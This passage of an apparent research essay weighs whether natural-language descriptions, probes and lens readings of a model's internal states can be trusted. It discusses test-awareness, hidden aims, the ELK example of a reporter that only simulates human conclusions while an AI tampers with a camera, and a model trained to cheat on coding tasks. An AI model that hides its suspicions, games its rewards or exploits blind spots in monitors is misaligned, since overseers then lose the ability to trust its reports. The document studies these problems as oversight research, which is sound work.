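Geiping could score a model's reports about its routing because the software logs every routing decision. No software logs whether a model suspects a test. If trust in a description requires an independent measurement, nobody can yet trust a description of that suspicion. The argument for the requirement goes like this:

1. The same text is compatible with several descriptions of the model's state that contradict one another.
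2. A fluent writer can make any of these descriptions convincing, so the wording doesn't indicate which one is true.
3. To trust a description is to rely on it rather than on its rivals.
4. Trust therefore needs evidence from outside the description.
5. If the rivals differ only in what they claim about the internal state, this evidence has to come from measuring the state or changing it.

Rival accounts have to contradict one another because, as Denamganaï points out, many different accounts can be true of one activation. For example, "the user asks about the law" and "the user asks about trademarks" can both be true.

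Step 5 is the most disputable, because outside evidence does not have to be a measurement. For example, the training data supported the NLA descriptions that mentioned Russian, although nobody had measured the state. But the data confirmed only the theme. Only a test of the state itself could show which of several internal states caused the Russian replies.

Šekrst and Geld make a similar point using an idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. A reader who accepts an NLA's claim about what a state does fails this test, because a false claim could have received the same reconstruction score, and the reader would have accepted the false claim instead.

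### Following up an untrusted report

A description can be useful even if nobody trusts it. The developers of NLAs recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses, and in their auditing experiment such hypotheses led auditors to a hidden aim.

Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works less well in the cases where people need it most. The origin of a hypothesis doesn't matter as long as someone can test it, and researchers can test hypotheses about ordinary behaviour by steering the model or searching its training data. But they have no known answer to check against when the hypothesis is that a model suspects it is being tested, or has a hidden aim that nobody deliberately gave it, so they can't confirm it.

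Partial tests may still be useful. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) uses the Jacobian Lens to list the words that an activation makes a model more likely to use. During some safety tests, the list included "fake" and "fictional", and removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. So researchers can change something related to the model's possible suspicion that it is being tested and see how its behaviour changes, although "fake" might refer only to how the prompt looks.

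Treating descriptions as hypotheses doesn't avoid the question of accuracy either, because following up a hypothesis takes time. Suppose that a state is present in 2% of 10,000 transcripts, or 200. A describer reports it in 60% of those (120 transcripts) and in 4% of the other 9,800 (392 transcripts). The probability that a report is right is

P(state | report) = (0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.04) = 0.012 / 0.0512 ≈ 0.23

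A describer can be useful even when most of its reports are false. In this invented example, if someone could check transcripts for the state, they would find it in about one in four of those the describer flags, compared with one in fifty picked at random.

However, the figure of 23% depends on the error rates. If the describer reported the state in 1% of the transcripts without it, a report would be right 55% of the time, compared with 11% if it did so in 10% of them. We can't work out the error rates from the number of reports alone, because a describer would also produce 512 reports if the state never occurred and it made a mistake in 5.12% of transcripts.

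As the objection says, we can use a description without believing it. But to decide whether a report is worth following up, we need at least a rough idea of the error rates, and someone has to measure those on cases where the state is known. Šekrst and Geld propose a stricter standard where mistakes would be more serious. They accept a published error rate for exploratory work, but for an audit they want any claim about what a state does to pass an intervention test first.

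### From checkable to uncheckable states

Perhaps we can measure error rates on states we can check and assume that they hold for the rest. Perez and Long (2023) proposed a careful version of this in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*. They wanted to find out whether a model has states such as pain or desire, which could matter morally but nobody knows how to measure. They would train the model to answer questions about itself that have known answers, such as how accurate it is on some topic or whether it wrote a given passage.

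Perez and Long propose leaving some kinds of question out of a model's training and using them as a test. In one example, the model learns to apply the concepts "uncertainty" and "task performance" to itself, and researchers then check whether it can also apply "internal representation" and "influenced your answer". If it can, they ask about "desire". Perez and Long hope that a model that applies the first four concepts to itself correctly will also apply "desire" correctly.

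A model asked about itself might answer from what people have written about AI. One proposed control is to train two copies of the model. The first learns to answer questions about itself along with general factual questions. The second learns the same factual questions, but impersonal questions replace the ones about itself. For example, it learns the average accuracy on a maths exam instead of its own accuracy. If the first copy is then more likely than the second to claim to have a desire, the difference should come from introspection.

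Geiping's results suggest a problem with this control. Training on next-token questions made his model more likely to report an injected concept, whether or not there was one. If Perez and Long's training had a similar effect, the comparison between copies would show a difference even if neither copy had access to the state.

We accept some reports from people that we can't check. Someone who says that cilantro tastes like soap to them may be the only one who knows whether this is true. Šekrst and Geld explain that we believe such reports because people are generally reliable about how things taste to them. We can also assume that other people's reports work much as our own do, since we have similar bodies and learned to talk about taste in similar ways. A language model learned the same words by imitating text, so we can't make that assumption about it. *Looking Inward* (2024) accordingly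 requires a model to answer from knowledge of its internal states, and not because its training data imply certain answers.

The held-out questions also can't test whether a model accurately reports states that no observer can verify, because researchers can only score questions whose answers they know. Geiping points out that Perez and Long want to learn about such states but train on ones that an observer could verify (along with trivia such as the model's name). Good results would show only that the skill transfers from some checkable states to others. Perez and Long don't claim to be confident that it would transfer to uncheckable ones, and they would also look for internal evidence, for example that a prediction of low reward helps to cause reports of pain.

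### A reporter that learns what people would conclude

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains how training on checkable cases could go wrong even if every training answer is correct. Its example is an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine.

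The AI must represent the tampering in some form, because otherwise it could not predict the video. So the developers add a reporter, a part of the network that uses the AI's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. Two different reporters would do well in this training:

- The direct translator looks up what the AI represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
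- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer.

In the training cases, people's conclusions are correct, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. When the AI undetectably tampers with the camera, the translator reports the tampering and the simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

Mistakes in the training data add to the problem because they would lead training to favour the simulator. If people label 10 of 1,000 cases wrongly, a perfect translator agrees with 990 labels and a perfect simulator agrees with all 1,000.

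Adding more checkable questions doesn't help by itself, because people know the answers to those too. Holding out some kinds of question, as Perez and Long propose, has the same problem if people supply the answers by judging what they can see.

Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a method fails, and they don't show that training would produce the simulator. They also find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, since the AI has already worked out what is happening. Their argument shows only that a perfect score on checkable cases doesn't guarantee honest answers on the others. Some evidence suggests the concern is realistic. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded NLAs for claims that a judge could confirm from the text, the descriptions became less likely to mention concepts that the experimenters had injected.

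Researchers can make the simulator fail in training by using cases that a person with only the text would get wrong, such as copies of a model that each keep a different word secret. If a describer does well on new secret words, we have some reason to trust it on further secret words. Whether we can also trust it about a model's suspicion of being tested depends on whether the model encodes suspicions and secret words in similar ways and whether the describer reads them in similar ways. We have little evidence about either.

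The diamond case is also easier in one respect, because there is a plain fact about whether the diamond is in the vault. Denamganaï distinguishes truths about the input, truths that depend on an activation alone, and truths about the whole computation, such as what a model intends. Only truths about the input can be checked without access to what the model knows. He argues that any experiment that labels accounts of the other two kinds as true or false either solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge or assumes it away.

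An error rate measured on claims about the input doesn't reliably bound the error rate for claims about intentions. Šekrst and Geld suggest treating it as a lower bound, which is a sensible precaution, but the rate for claims about intentions could turn out to be lower.

### Measurements that also need interpretation

Like a language description, a probe doesn't give direct access to a model's internal state. Geiping objects that a probe is itself an interpretation of the activations, fitted to data that somebody chose.

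Singh and colleagues show that an exact reading can mean very little. They took short descriptions of actions, some of which were ethical violations, labeled them at random and fitted a probe to the labels. The probe still gave a definite reading for every text from the model's activations, but the reading didn't correspond to anything with a name. A language model that tried to predict the readings from examples did hardly better than if it had always chosen the more common one.

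A measurement designed to capture something meaningful, such as the strength of a belief, can also be partly predictable from the words in the input alone. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models a false claim, for instance that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly the models' internal states favoured the correct answer and the false one. The models could partly predict these measurements, which looked like introspection about their beliefs. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier only on the input vectors for the two names, such as "France" and "Rome". For the correct answer, the classifier predicted the measurement in 50% of cases for Llama-3-70B and 57% for Gemma-3-27B, while the models themselves did so in 46% and 48%.

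These results count against treating any one instrument as the truth, but the requirement doesn't need a perfect instrument. A second method can still provide evidence if it goes wrong in different cases from the first. Suppose that a probe has the same error rates as the describer in the invented example and that their errors are unrelated. A report from either one multiplies the odds that the state is present by 0.60 / 0.04 = 15. If both report it, the odds become

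(0.02 / 0.98) × 15 × 15 ≈ 4.6

which is a probability of 82%. If the probe always makes the same mistakes as the describer, its agreement adds nothing and the probability stays at 23%.

Agreement is therefore weaker evidence the more the errors overlap. Šekrst and Geld give the example of Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping his hoof. A commission of experts apparently confirmed the ability. Then the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they didn't know, and Hans failed, because he had been responding to the questioner's posture. The experts' agreement was weak evidence because they had all watched Hans under the same conditions.

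Agreement between the Jacobian Lens and NLAs is some evidence that a finding is correct, because the two methods work differently. Unlike NLAs, the lens has no verbalizer that could make up a description or supply the answer from its own training. Both methods have detected the hidden aim of pleasing reward models. The lens found "reward" or "bias" on ordinary prompts in a model trained to have this aim, and found neither word on any prompt in a version trained without it.

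But the same thing can cause errors in both methods. The lens also found words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" in a model that researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. These words were already common after the model had been trained on invented documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. An NLA could well pick up the same ideas. The two methods would then agree about which ideas were present in the model, but their agreement wouldn't show that the model intended to deceive anyone. To find out whether two methods share such errors, researchers have to test them on cases with known answers.

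### Measuring a sample

Being able to measure a state removes some of the need for a description of it. Once researchers have a good probe for a particular state, they should probably use it instead of a verbalizer, because the probe takes less compute and can't invent details.

But researchers could make attribution graphs for only a sample of transcripts, compare them with the descriptions, and apply the resulting error rates to similar transcripts. The sample has to be fairly large. If a describer reports the state in 4 of 100 transcripts that lack it, its true rate of false reports could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. With the other numbers from the example, a report would be right 55% of the time if the rate is 1%, but only 11% of the time if it is 10%. With 40 false reports in 1,000 such transcripts, the range narrows to between about 18% and 29%.

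Rare states are a further difficulty because a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would include only about 20 with the state, too few to estimate the 60% well. Researchers would probably plant the state to get more cases, and would then have to check whether the describer does equally well on natural ones.

An NLA's descriptions are also useful because they can include things nobody was looking for, whereas a probe measures only what its designer thought of. Researchers can then decide whether to measure those things. Šekrst and Geld propose a way to do this with less work. An auditor edits the part of a description that explains what a state does, as in the rhyme experiment. If the reconstruction stays the same, its score doesn't support the explanation. If it changes, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether the model's behaviour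 changes as the explanation predicts. Vectors from unrelated edits would again be a useful control.

### What tracking leaves open

To track an internal state, a description must agree with it and change with it, and change alone is easy to fake. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to the AI's internal state. A human simulator, which answers as a person watching the video would, could adapt by working out which situations are compatible with the video and using the internal state as a source of randomness to pick one. Its answers would then change with the state but be no more accurate than guesses. The agreement condition excludes such a reporter, but we can test for agreement only where we know the right answer.

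A description that meets both conditions can still be wrong about what the state represents. Šekrst and Geld imagine a state that is active whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso. It might represent Texas, those three cities, or large cities in the southern United States. A description that mentioned Texas whenever the state was active would track it equally well in all three cases. Researchers could rule out some of these possibilities by testing other cities, such as Atlanta, but they would have to think of the possibilities first. Singh and colleagues make the same point about introspection, arguing that one state can vary with another without being about it.

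Even a correct name for a state doesn't explain what the state does. A report can also change along with a state without depending on it, as in causal bypassing.

For some purposes, a description doesn't need to name the internal state exactly. An overseer who only wants to know which transcripts to exclude from a safety evaluation may not care whether the model believed it was being tested or merely found the prompt artificial. The difference matters once developers make their tests look realistic, because a describer that responds only to artificial prompts would miss the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

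### When a description doesn't mention a state

An overseer can treat the absence of a plan from the descriptions as evidence that a model is not planning only if the describer reports plans more often when they exist than when they don't. In the invented example, the describer reports 60% of real cases and has a false report rate of 4%, so the absence of a report lowers the probability of the state from 2% to 0.8%. If it reported only 4% of real cases, the probability would stay at 2%.

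Some states may rarely appear in a model's own reports because the model doesn't hold them in a form that it can put into words. To study this, the researchers in *Verbalizable Representations* measured how a small change to an activation affects the final layer at the same token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer. For an activation h, the lens then gives the word probabilities

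softmax(W · norm(J h))

where "norm" rescales the vector and W turns the result into a score for each word. Each word in the model's vocabulary thus has its own direction in the activations. At any moment, a combination of up to about 25 of these directions accounted for at most 10% of the variance of an activation.

The part of a concept's vector made up of word directions holds only about 6–7% of the vector's variance, but it has most of the influence on what the model reports. The researchers split each concept's vector into this part and a remainder, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped the word part for that of another concept, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the remainder instead, scaled to the same strength, this happened in 5% of trials.

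A model can also use information that is missing from the part of its internal state that the lens reads. Claude can continue a text, breaking lines at roughly the right width, which requires some count of characters. As it did so, no numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked Claude for the length of a line, numbers did appear. Claude answered 46, and after the same replacement it answered 65.

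Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such processing to the way the brain adjusts our posture without our noticing. The count is easy to put into words, and Claude could report it when asked. But a model asked more generally what it is doing might leave the count out, because the task had not made it available to report. A specific question seems to make such information reportable, so the overseer has to know what to ask about.

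The lens only has directions for single tokens, so it misses concepts that take several. The researchers also suspect that the model may represent some small numbers along directions other than those for the number words. The figures therefore don't mean that 90% of what a model represents can't be put into words. A verbalizer receives the whole activation, so it may be able to describe things that the model would not report. But an NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the model and may have inherited some of the same limits.

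People may also have no words for some internal states. In the vault example, the AI might represent what is at each point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". A translator can convert the first into the second by checking which place contains the diamond. But if an AI uses a concept that no combination of human concepts matches, even an honest description can only approximate it, and may leave out the part that matters for the AI's behaviour.
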